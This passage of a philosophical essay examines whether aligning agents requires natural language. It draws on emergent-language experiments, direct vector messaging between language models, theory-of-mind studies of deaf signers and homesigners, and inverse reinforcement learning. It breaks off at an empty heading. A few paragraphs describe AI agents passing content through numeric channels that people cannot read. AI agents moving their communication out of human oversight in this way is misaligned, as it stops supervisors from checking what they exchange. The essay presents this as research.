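Neural networks can learn to communicate without starting from any human language. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a signalling game with inputs made of features and values, like the evenings above. In the version they studied most closely, the sender saw two features with 100 possible values each and sent three symbols, and the receiver had to name both values. The researchers kept a tenth of the 10,000 combinations out of training, then tested the networks on them. Many pairs got more than 98 per cent of these new combinations right.

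To find out whether the codes were compositional, Chaabouni and colleagues measured how far each position in a message was about one feature only:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

*L* is the length of the message, and *H* is the amount of information in the symbol *s* at position *j*. *I* is how much that symbol reveals about a feature, taken first for the feature it reveals most about and then for the feature it reveals second most about. The 20-word code for evenings, with one position per feature, scores 1. The networks' codes that had more than 98 per cent success on new combinations scored between 0.02 and 0.72. The researchers tested three measures of compositionality across 141 versions of the game and found a significant correlation with success on new combinations in only four versions.

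In one of the more orderly codes, for example, the third symbol alone let the receiver identify the first feature 89 per cent of the time, and the second symbol alone let it identify the second feature 68 per cent of the time. The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but it resolved whatever ambiguity the other two left. When Chaabouni and colleagues combined it with either of them, the receiver identified the corresponding feature every time.

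So a code can cover new combinations without being compositional, at least by these measures. Compositionality still helped. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on the formula, 90 per cent had an accuracy above 80 per cent on new combinations. The more compositional codes were also easier for new receivers to learn, which matters to a principal who wants to instruct many agents. These results support the claim that compositionality is useful, but not that it is necessary.

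In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) found that, depending on the task, codes without compositional structure can match or outperform compositional ones in learning speed and generalization. For example, if the task scrambles the inputs in some arbitrary way, a code with the same scrambling makes the receiver's job easier.

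Auersperger and Pecina (2022) replied in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that these tests were too easy. They repeated Chaabouni and colleagues' game but let one value appear in only three training combinations, then tested the networks on the other 196 combinations containing it. Networks of the original design got 91 per cent of ordinary new combinations right and none of those with the rare value. Networks whose design favoured compositional codes got 98 per cent of the ordinary combinations right and 42 per cent of those with the rare value. No run with a low score on the formula above, or on a similar measure, succeeded with the rare value.

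This better represents the cases that matter in delegation, since an owner may have mentioned the cat's seizures only once. But the networks differed in their internal design as well as in their codes, so the design could explain both the compositional messages and the better results. The original networks scored higher on the third measure of compositionality.

All of these games involve only trivial composition. *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) identifies assumptions common in earlier models that guarantee this. Roughly, if the receiver only has to recover a target from a fixed set of states, each signal adds its own piece of information, like a box on the owner's form. Function words therefore need a different game. In the paper's game, two networks saw a changing set of objects that differed in features such as size and shade, and the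 sender used two signals to pick out the object with the most or least of some feature. When the receiver was designed to attend to one feature at a time, one signal came to mean something like "size" and the other worked like "-est" or "least". With two features, these pairs succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Networks without this design succeeded 98 per cent of the time but developed nothing resembling a function word. With three features, success rates for both designs fell to around 70 per cent.

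Agents can also learn negation. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) studies games with more states than symbols, where agents can communicate every state only by using a symbol for "not". In the original version, this symbol and its function were built into the agents, so the paper introduces a variant in which they have to agree on the symbol themselves. *CtD* (2026) reports codes with perfect accuracy and perfect compositionality on some datasets. Its networks first learn to break objects down into basic concepts and then learn to combine them.

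*From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes language models that invented a code and passed it from one generation to the next. Signals for whole objects gradually acquired parts. Those models had already learned from human text, so this is weak evidence about agents with no language. Chaabouni and colleagues' networks are better evidence because they had no language. No invented code has yet come close to the range of English, but these experiments make it hard to argue that only natural language can have compositional structure.

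### Messages made of numbers

Language models take in and produce text, but they compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers have begun to let models send these vectors to each other directly, and *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for doing so. A token, meaning a word or part of one, carries at most about 15 to 17 bits because the model picks it from a fixed vocabulary. The vector behind it often has 4,096 numbers or more. At 32 bits each, 4,096 numbers take up 131,072 bits, and they can record which other words the model could have produced and how uncertain the choice was, details that text usually omits. However, the receiver may be able to use only part of what the vector can store, and about 8,200 tokens have the same raw capacity.

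Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate one model's stored vectors into a form that a model from a different family could use. On multiple-choice questions, the receiving model did about 3 to 5 per cent better than when the first model sent it a written analysis, and it answered about 2.5 times as fast. Both models were given the same question, so the vectors mostly conveyed how the sender had processed material the receiver already had. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, designed their translator for models given different material. It sends a summary of the information the receiver lacks. In early tests, it was 8.5 times as fast as text, and exact-match scores improved by 23 per cent.

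Better answers don't prove that the receiver understood the message, because extra vectors might help a model for other reasons. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by swapping in a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. They used two sizes of one model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

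| Test and model | Right message, compared with none | Wrong message, compared with none | Right message, compared with wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| GSM8K, 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On MATH-500, more than half of each gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. The other 1.9 points of the larger model's gain could be chance, because the test used only 40 problems. The smaller model did get something specific from the right message on both tests. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives stronger evidence that agents can pass specific content without words. Removing the vectors, mixing them up between examples or replacing selected parts changed the receiver's behaviour as the researchers had predicted. These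 results used an adapter trained for the particular task.

Vector messages work only if the receiver can use the sender's numbers. *Agent Primitives* (2026) ensures this by using only agents that run the same model, while Fu and colleagues had to train a translator. In these experiments, the messages carry help with answering questions rather than one party's wishes, so none of them tests alignment directly. The models' vectors also come from training on human text, so natural language may have been necessary for building the channel even if the messages contain none.

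Vector messages are awkward for LaCroix, who denies that language models have language in the relevant sense. If LaCroix is right about the models, two of them that became robustly aligned by exchanging vectors would refute the claim that natural language is necessary. If the models do have language, they satisfy LaCroix's condition no matter what they exchange.

### Reading thoughts directly

The hardest case for step 6 is a channel with no messages. Suppose a device could read what the owner wants directly from their brain and pass it on to the sitter. It would convey everything a letter could and probably more, including the owner's memory of how their mother kept the kitchen.

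LaCroix answers this in a footnote that appears in the 2022 preprint but not in the 2024 article. The answer relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 language of thought hypothesis, according to which thinking takes place in a mental language, "mentalese", that has parts and rules for combining them. If so, LaCroix argues, the device transmits language after all, and the difference between mentalese and speech matters no more than the difference between speech and signing.

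This reply depends on the hypothesis that thoughts have language-like parts, which many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a major debate over whether the mind has a classical architecture, which works with structured symbols, or a connectionist one, which works more like a neural network. Good performance can't settle the debate because, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out, a system can behave systematically without anyone having shown that its internal representations are systematic. If thoughts don't have language-like parts, the device is a straightforward counterexample.

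Even if Fodor was right, Mentalese isn't a natural language. He argued that infants and animals think without having learned one, so LaCroix's reply would imply that a dog has a language of the relevant kind. Yet LaCroix describes linguistic communication as unique to humans and says that it uses signals with conventional meanings. Mentalese would have parts, unlike the red and blue lids, but it would lack their conventional meanings, because nobody agreed on what a pattern of brain activity should mean.

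LaCroix could drop the requirement of convention and count anything with the right structure as language. Another footnote in the preprint goes further and states that any solution to a sufficiently complex alignment problem has to cover new cases and be systematic, so "such a solution will be inherently linguistic". On this definition, logic, computer code, vectors and mind-reading all count as language if they work well enough. The necessity claim is then safe from counterexamples, but only because "language" now means any channel that works well enough.

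Some of the network codes handled new combinations almost perfectly while scoring close to zero for compositionality. If those codes count as language, compositionality can't be what defines language. If they don't, at least one kind of generalization is possible without language. LaCroix could avoid this dilemma by saying in advance what structure a channel needs, for example that it must express exceptions and conditions in reusable parts. Researchers could then look for a channel that lacks that structure but still conveys complicated goals. This version of the claim would be more interesting because it could turn out to be false.

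### A necessary structure or a necessary medium

A message's structure is how the sender builds it, and its medium is what the sender builds it in. The two can vary separately. The owner's tick-box form keeps the structure of "warm, dim and quiet" without using sentences. The owner could also use sentences without that structure, by having the sitter memorize 1,024 English passphrases, so that "the heron flies at noon" means a warm house with dim lights and the windows shut. Every message would be good English, but the sitter couldn't understand a new one. A sitter with the form can understand new combinations, so in this case that ability depends on the structure rather than the medium.

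Function words make the required structure richer, but logic and code have equivalents. The best case for step 6 is therefore that detailed goals need a channel with reusable parts and ways to express exceptions, conditions and things that haven't happened. The networks' tangled codes cast some doubt even on this claim, though only for simple lists of features. LaCroix's conclusion that alignment is impossible without *natural language* needs a separate argument about the medium itself.

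Some arguments for natural language are practical. People already share one, and can't send each other vectors. Liu considers readability the decisive advantage of text, because it lets people check what AI agents are telling each other. This gives a human supervisor a reason to want the agents to use words, but it doesn't show that the agents need words to be aligned with each other. A human owner who wants to explain "never" and "unless" to a sitter will nearly always have to use language, because people have few other channels that can express them, while a machine delegating to another machine may have several.

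## Evidence from human cooperation and development

Most of LaCroix's empirical support for the claim that robust alignment requires natural language comes from humans. Parents have always created agents who have human-level intelligence, may not share their values, and are only partly under their control. Yet many children grow up wanting roughly what the people around them want. LaCroix follows the writer Brian Christian in calling this a "proof of concept" for alignment, and attributes much of it to language, because adults use language to pass on subtle, long-standing norms.

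Children show that intelligent agents can be aligned, at least to the extent that families succeed at it, but they don't show that language is responsible. Nearly every child who learns to talk also inherits human emotions, depends on adults for food and affection, copies them, and is scolded by them. To find out what language contributes, researchers have to compare people who have language with people who don't, or stop people from using it.

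### Gossip and delayed returns

The evolutionary part of LaCroix's case comes from the philosophers Ronald Planer and Kim Sterelny, who wrote a 2021 book on the origins of language. At some point our ancestors moved to delayed-return cooperation, where one party helps now and the other repays later. This tempts people to accept help and never return it. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* quotes Planer and Sterelny's view that such cooperation became stable only when people could track each other's reputations "via gossip or its equivalent". As groups spread out, their members also needed to report events that had happened "elsewhere and elsewhen".

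Suppose a house sitter could steal £20 from a drawer, but would lose £100 of future work if other owners heard about it. If the chance of their hearing is *q*, honesty pays when 100*q* is at least 20, or when *q* is at least one in five. The chance may be lower than that if owners never talk to each other about sitters, and gossip can easily raise it above that level. But whether honesty pays depends only on *q*, so any other way of spreading the news would also work, and star ratings on a website can do much of this.

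Owners learn about the sitter through gossip, but the sitter doesn't learn from it how a particular owner wants the house run. The evidence about reputation therefore supports language as a means of enforcement more than as a means of describing goals.

The order of events also counts against LaCroix's view. In Planer and Sterelny's account, new forms of cooperation created the need for better communication, so some of that cooperation must have come first. LaCroix reasonably finds it hard to imagine robust cooperation evolving without more complex communication, but that communication need not be language. The preprint makes the same point about the control of fire, which probably required better communication than other great apes have, "though not necessarily language".

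LaCroix also grants, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that people with enough common ground can commit to a joint task without complex language, but need richer language as their common ground shrinks. This is plausible, but it makes the need for language depend on how much two parties already share, and the necessity claim has no such condition.

### Understanding that someone is mistaken

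LaCroix argues that people can understand each other's intentions "precisely because" they can communicate in language. Most of the relevant research concerns theory of mind, the ability to think about what other people believe, want and intend. Psychologists usually test it by checking whether someone recognizes that another person has a false belief. In the original test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is away. Children have to predict where Maxi will look for it. Younger children point to where the chocolate really is, but most answer correctly from about age four or five.

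An agent who can't do this may misread instructions. Suppose the sitter has moved the cat's pills out of the blue tin and put mints in it. The owner, who doesn't know, rings to ask the sitter to give the cat something from the blue tin. A sitter who assumes that the owner knows about the swap will conclude that the owner wants the cat to have a mint.

De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, propose a reason why grammar might help children understand false beliefs. "The woman said she found her slipper" can be true even if she actually found a mouse. Sentences like this put a false statement inside a true one, which is hard to do with a picture. They tested 258 children aged three to five over several months. At first, vocabulary, self-control and understanding of these sentences all contributed to success on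 false-belief tasks. By the last round, understanding the sentences was the main direct influence. The evidence is correlational, but the study's size and repeated tests make it fairly good. Studies of children learning Cantonese have not found that they need this grammar before they can understand false beliefs.

Deaf children are a sharper test because some learn language late for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. At least 90 per cent have hearing parents, few of whom can sign. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (Begby, 2023) describes an influential 1995 study in which 65 per cent of such children, aged 8 to 13, failed a false-belief test. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth develop on the usual schedule, so deafness itself isn't the cause. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* (2020) reports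 a similar pattern in the brains of 12 children who were first exposed to American Sign Language up to seven years late. A region that normally specialises in thinking about other people's thoughts responded less selectively in these children, much as it does in younger children with about as much experience of language.

### Signers in Nicaragua

Nicaragua had no schools for the deaf until the late 1970s, and most deaf children grew up without language. When a school in Managua brought some of them together, they invented a sign language in the playground, and each new group of children made it richer. The first group's version had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

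*Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared these first signers, by then adults, with younger signers who had learned the richer language. Participants described short videos and completed picture stories about people with false beliefs. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) explains that only participants who used signs for mental states passed the false-belief task, and all of them belonged to the younger group. Two years later, many of the first signers had learned such signs from younger people and could pass too. They had already had 25 years of social experience, so it's hard to explain the change by that alone.

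Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 deaf people on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. In one of their picture stories, a boy thinks he has hooked a fish but has caught an old boot, and the participant chooses what to put in the boy's thought bubble. Ten of the 11 people who had started to sign by the age of 10 passed, compared with four of the 11 who had started later. The number of years they had been signing made no significant difference.

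The participants also retold a silent cartoon about a man tempted to keep money that a woman has dropped. Fluent signers mentioned eight mental states in their retellings. Early learners mentioned an average of 6.5 of these and late learners 5.6, a difference that could be due to chance. But of the eight people who had failed the false-belief test, only three mentioned that the woman didn't know about her loss, and only two mentioned a later deception. These people could talk about wanting, doubting and deciding, but had trouble mainly when a character was ignorant or deceived.

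Morgan and Kegl suggest that the age of 10 is a turning point. It can't be an absolute one, because three of the late learners who passed had started at 14 and the fourth at 29. The learner who started at 29 also mentioned all eight mental states.

All of these people had some sign language by the time of the tests. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied four deaf adults, aged 26 to 35, who had never acquired a sign language. Researchers call such people homesigners because they communicate with their families through gestures they invented themselves. Gagne and Coppola compared them with six of the first Managua signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers who, like the homesigners, had little schooling.

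To avoid explaining anything in words, Gagne and Coppola let the participants make the mistakes themselves. Each participant chose the best of three plates of cookies, picked the one with four on it and discovered that those four were fake. They also opened a matchbox and found a key. Then a newcomer arrived, and participants earned money by predicting what this person would do. The right answers were that the newcomer would choose the four fake cookies and would use the matchbox to light a candle or cigarette rather than to open a lock. These are the numbers who got them right:

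| | Homesigners (of 4) | First Managua signers (of 6) | Unschooled Spanish speakers (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake cookies** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Key in the matchbox** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The homesigners did as well as the others at working out what another person could see and how it looked from that person's side. They had difficulty only with mistaken beliefs, and everyone who gave a wrong answer predicted that the newcomer would act as if they knew the truth.

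Four homesigners is a small sample, though. Half of the Spanish speakers also failed both tests, and if each homesigner had the same 50% chance of failing both, all four would do so about one time in 16.

Begby thinks the Spanish speakers' results invalidate the experiment, because some of them did worse than we would expect of a five-year-old despite having had a full language since birth. Begby also finds the homesigners' failure hard to reconcile with how they live. They make sure someone is looking before they gesture, check whether that person has understood, and try again differently if not. Gagne and Coppola themselves describe the homesigners' social lives as relatively typical. Begby argues that researchers can't call theory of mind essential to everyday life and also say that homesigners lack it without any sign of trouble.

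Other results are just as mixed. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22 in Peru. Older participants with more language experience were more likely to pass the cookie test, but language experience didn't predict success on the other test. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) discusses a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores. However, the study probably tested them in writing, which may have distorted the results.

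Begby's criticism shows that people can fail false-belief tests and still be aware of other minds. It explains less well why Pyers and Senghas's signers improved as their language did, or why Morgan and Kegl's participants left out the same two mental states that the test required. Most likely, language helps people reason explicitly about mistaken beliefs, but they can manage much of social life without such reasoning.

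None of these experiments measured whether people's goals were aligned. According to Gagne and Coppola, the homesigners had fairly typical social and working lives, so people presumably gave them jobs to do. A study of how well they carried out those jobs, and what happened when the jobs got complicated, would bear more directly on LaCroix's claim than these experiments do. Researchers would still disagree about whether homesigners lack language. Gagne and Coppola report that mature homesign has word-like and sentence-like structure, while Begby says that it shows only minimal signs of syntax.

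### People who lose their language

A stroke can cause severe aphasia, in which an adult loses most of the ability to speak and understand speech. In 2000, the psychologists Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with aphasia who had hardly any grammar left but did well on tests of whether he could recognize other people's false beliefs. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reviewed such evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) and concluded that people with severe aphasia can often still reason about other minds, and that the brain's language areas show little activity when healthy people do the same.

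This counts against LaCroix's remark that we understand each other's intentions because we can talk. It weakens the main argument much less, because that argument is about conveying information between people. A patient may know what the nurse believes and still be unable to explain how the living room should look. LaCroix assumes, as the review's title states, that language is primarily for communication.

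Another objection is that the patients learned about minds while they still had language. Morgan and Kegl note that Siegal and Varley themselves later proposed a critical period for theory of mind, in which children need to hear people discuss what others think. On that view, an adult who loses language can keep the understanding of minds they gained through it, while a child who never had language may not develop the same understanding. Studies of people with aphasia can therefore show that language isn't needed to use an ability, but showing that it isn't needed to acquire one requires studying people who never had a language.

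Alignment works the same way. A sitter who has looked after the same house for 20 years, talking with the owner every week, might have a stroke and lose all language. If the sitter still runs the house as the owner wants, the two are robustly aligned even though they can no longer use language to communicate. This contradicts LaCroix's claim if the claim is taken literally, but LaCroix could easily amend it to say that the two must have been able to communicate through language at some point. The sitter would then not be evidence against the claim, but a homesigner who ran the house equally well would be, unless homesign counts as language.

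### Helping without words

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed in 2006 that 18-month-olds help strangers without being asked. When an adult dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, many of the infants picked it up and handed it over. They helped much less often if the adult had thrown it down on purpose. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped in at least one of several similar situations. In later work, 14-month-olds helped in the simplest situations.

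These infants had heard a lot of speech, and many could say a few words, so they were not without language. But they understood the adult's goal even though the adult didn't use language to convey it. Infants may also understand that other people can have false beliefs. In non-verbal experiments described in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, where infants between 6 and 24 months looked, and for how long, suggested that they expected people to act on false beliefs. De Villiers and de Villiers warn that many laboratories have failed to reproduce such findings.

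LaCroix's preprint mentions the helping experiments but emphasises that children begin to make categorical moral judgements and to feel obligations later, at around three, when their language is also becoming more complex. Their memory and self-control are improving at the same age, so the timing alone doesn't show whether language, memory or self-control is responsible.

Chimpanzees sometimes help too. According to the preprint, they are more likely to help when no food is involved, when they can see what the other party wants and when that party isn't a chimpanzee. LaCroix describes the moral behaviour of other primates as only "proto-moral", which may be right. But the necessity claim is about alignment, and an agent doesn't need morals to carry out a task as its principal wants.

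A guide dog is a harder case for LaCroix. The owner's life can depend on the dog, which has learned a few dozen commands one by one and can't say anything back. Yet trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to walk forward when a car is coming, so the dog serves what the owner wants and not just what the owner has said. If robustness is judged by the stakes, a good guide dog comes close to robust alignment without language.

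LaCroix can answer by restricting the claim to complex goals, since getting somebody safely across a road involves far fewer conditions and exceptions than an owner's wishes for a house. Language also plays a part in training each guide dog, which takes months and uses methods that people describe to one another in words.

### Letting people talk

In experiments with healthy adults, researchers can allow or prevent communication. In a typical social dilemma, each member of a group can keep some money or pay it into a fund that the experimenter increases and shares out equally. The group earns the most if everyone pays in, but each member earns more by keeping the money. Daniel Balliet combined many such experiments in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) and found that communication increased cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve,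 the average group that communicated cooperated more than about 84 per cent of groups that didn't.

Promises made in these discussions aren't binding, so a purely selfish player should ignore them. Everyone already knows the payoffs, so the discussions must work by changing what people intend to do, or what they expect of each other, rather than by explaining the game. The result bears on LaCroix's claim that alignment is about information rather than values, because talking may well affect both.

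Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). Both use language, so the mere use of language doesn't explain the difference. Meeting in person adds faces, tones of voice and perhaps some embarrassment about letting down people you've just met. But it also lets people say more in the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to anything non-verbal.

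In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), the economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied a situation closer to delegation. Participants played a manager and a team of employees whose output depended on whoever worked least. Suppose each hour of work costs an employee £5, and every employee earns £6 for each hour worked by the person who works least. If everyone works 40 hours, each gains £40. If one person works 40 hours and another works none, the first loses £200. Working hard therefore makes sense only if you expect everyone else to do the same. In the experiment, teams gradually came to do very little work when the manager didn't intervene.

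Managers could then raise the bonus or send messages, and messages were more effective at getting teams out of the trap. In the best messages, managers asked for a specific high level of effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and reminded the employees that they were well paid. A manager could make the request by writing a number on a card, but the other two parts are harder to convey without language, and they seem to have helped.

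Both sets of experiments support the modest claim that alignment is usually worse without communication. They don't compare language with an equally rich non-linguistic channel, and some groups without communication still cooperated. All the participants had also learned the rules through language. Experiments that compare teaching by words with teaching by demonstration come closer to the evidence LaCroix needs.

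### From people to any two agents

Even perfect evidence that people need language to align with each other would not show that any two agents need it, because the need could be specific to humans. For example, people need sleep to remember a telephone number for ten years because of how human memory works, but a number can be stored in a notebook without sleep.

LaCroix (2024) asks "how or whether" the human evidence carries over to AI, and relies on the argument from missing information to support the claim that it does. LaCroix also suggests that a superintelligent machine would share very little common ground with people, which would make language more important between them than between two neighbours. This reasoning doesn't apply to two machines that have the same memories.

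Machines share a human need for language only if the reason for that need also applies to them. People rely on gossip partly because they can't inspect a record of everything their neighbours have done, but some machines keep such records. People also describe their wishes in words partly because they can't copy them into someone else's head. Other reasons may apply to any observer, whether a toddler, a chimpanzee or a computer. For example, if a person's behaviour fits many different goals, the behaviour alone doesn't show which one the person has.

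Infants, guide dogs and homesigners come closest in nature to showing that agents can be robustly aligned without natural language. But infants and guide dogs have only helped with simple goals, and nobody has yet tested homesigners on anything like the owner's house.

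## Learning goals from demonstrations

LaCroix's second argument for the necessity claim is an analogy with early "symbolic" AI, so it doesn't depend on how people or animals cooperate. Symbolic AI was limited because hand-written rules couldn't cover every situation. Machine learning did better because its systems learn most of their rules from data. But programmers still write the objective function themselves, and LaCroix argues that these rigid objectives will prevent robust alignment, just as rigid rules held back symbolic AI. LaCroix concludes that we need a more flexible way to pass on goals, and that it has to be language.

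### Rigid rules and rigid objectives

The history of symbolic AI is awkward for this conclusion because it seems to favour demonstrations over language. The rules failed partly because people couldn't put some of their knowledge into words, and researchers got around this by giving machines examples instead. If people have the same problem stating their goals, the obvious remedy is to let machines learn those from examples too.

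The best reply is that the old systems failed because they had only words. A sitter who has to keep the living room cosy can draw on experience, ask what to do about the draught and accept a correction next week. On this view, experience supplies the knowledge that nobody can state, and language is how the sitter learns which part of it to use. That's plausible, but it doesn't show that language is the only way to learn this, since a photograph of the room on a good evening might also work.

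A fixed objective also need not be rigid in the way LaCroix fears. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot a permanent objective to maximise the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. What the robot tries to achieve still changes as it learns more about the human. This leaves open whether it can learn enough without language.

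### Working backwards from behaviour

LaCroix considers inverse reinforcement learning as a possible exception to the argument. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function and the machine learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour.

The learner needs a model of the environment, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and what those actions lead to. It also needs an assumption about the person, usually that they choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. It then searches for reward functions that would lead such a person to behave as they did. Many usually fit, so the learner needs a further rule to pick one, such as choosing the function that makes the observed behaviour score higher than the alternatives by the widest margin.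 Finally, the learner works out how to maximise that function, perhaps in situations the person never faced.

Learning goals from demonstrations can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without travellers having to explain these trade-offs. Recommendations based on the inferred preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

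A small example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose the owner's house has a study, a hall and a kitchen in a row. Every 15 minutes, the owner can stay put or move to a neighbouring room. Wherever they start, they head for the kitchen and stay there. Let *s*, *h* and *k* be the rewards for spending 15 minutes in the study, hall and kitchen, and suppose each period counts half as much as the one before. Staying in the kitchen for good is then worth *k* + *k*/2 + *k*/4 and so on, which comes to 2*k*. From the study, walking through the hall to the kitchen is worth *h* + *k*, while staying in the study for good is worth 2*s*. If we compare all the options in this way, the owner's behaviour turns out to be optimal whenever

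$$k \ge h \quad \text{and} \quad h + k \ge 2s$$

Very different reward functions meet these conditions:

| Study | Hall | Kitchen | What the owner wants | Where they would go if the kitchen were closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | To be in the kitchen | Either room |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | To be out of the study | The hall |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | The kitchen, or failing that the study | The study |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Either room |

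The row of zeros fits because, if nothing matters to the owner, every way of spending the evening is optimal, including this one. This ambiguity matters if decorators are in the kitchen and the sitter has to choose another room to heat, because the table doesn't determine which one.

The learner can narrow this down by assuming that people choose better options more often, instead of always choosing the best. An owner with no preferences would then wander at random, so the zeros no longer fit. An owner who only wanted to be out of the study would drift between the hall and the kitchen, so that row doesn't fit either. To tell the other two apart, the learner would have to carefully count the owner's occasional detours.

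### Goals and mistakes

Ruling out the zeros required an assumption about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without one. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Even if the learner knows the person's behaviour π perfectly, it still has to find a pair that satisfies

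$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the owner leaves the back door unlocked two nights a week. They may want it locked every night and sometimes forget, or they may want it unlocked on those two nights. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that *every* reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

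Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one that fits. One is that the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Another is that the person's only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person has the opposite goals and gets every decision exactly wrong. This takes hardly any more code, because it only adds two minus signs. So an owner who locks the door most nights might want to be burgled but be very bad at making it happen.

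Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to include the details of human irrationality. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because a planner can ignore the reward function in those too.

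This is an impossibility result, which is what LaCroix needs to support the strongest reading of the claim. But it also applies to speech, which is a kind of behaviour. An owner who says "please lock the back door" could in principle want it open and habitually say the opposite of what they want. A sitter would dismiss this as ridiculous, but only by relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They argue that people must share such assumptions and can't have learned them from observation alone. A learner with these assumptions can use them to interpret demonstrations as well as sentences. The result therefore shows that behaviour alone isn't enough, but not that language is what's missing.

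### Which ambiguities matter

Some ambiguities don't affect what anyone should do. For example, doubling the rewards for all three rooms leaves the owner's best route unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which ambiguities about rewards remain given several kinds of data.

In one harmless ambiguity, called potential shaping, the person gets a bonus but later loses points that offset it. Suppose the owner gains 1 point for entering the hall, loses 1 for each further 15 minutes there and loses 2 on leaving. Since later points count for less, the gains and losses cancel out, and no route becomes better or worse. Skalse and colleagues find that when an agent acts in the same environment as the person it learned from, most of the remaining ambiguities are of this harmless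 kind. They exclude the row of zeros by assuming that someone who is indifferent between several options will sometimes take each of them.

Inferring goals gets harder when the environment changes. Suppose the owner opens a window every evening, even though rain comes in half the time. They might value a dry airing at 2 and a wet one at 0, or, if they rely on the rain to water the ferns, a wet airing at 2 and a dry one at 0. Opening the window is worth 1 on average in both cases, so if keeping it shut is worth 0.5, either preference would explain what the owner does. Now suppose the sitter also looks after a second house, where rain comes in nine times out of ten. Opening the window there is worth 0.2 if the owner prefers dry airings and 1.8 if they prefer wet ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, the inferred rewards can be almost anything wherever the effects of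 actions have changed. The proof requires rewards to depend on how an action turns out, as they do here.

A slightly wrong model of the person can also cause large errors, and according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the standard models of human choice have this problem. When β is 1, an owner who prefers open windows by 0.01 opens them 50.25 per cent of the time, compared with 49.75 per cent for an owner who prefers them shut by the same amount. If a habit missing from the model changes the rate by one percentage point, the learner can infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on cases like this, where all the rewards are close to zero. An owner who hardly cares about the windows loses little when the sitter gets them wrong.

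More worryingly, Skalse and Abate show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, the inferred reward function may be almost unrelated to the true one, because bonuses and repayments like those in the hall no longer cancel out. These are worst cases, and they cite experiments in which the errors shrank as the models of people became more realistic.

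### Watching people in different circumstances

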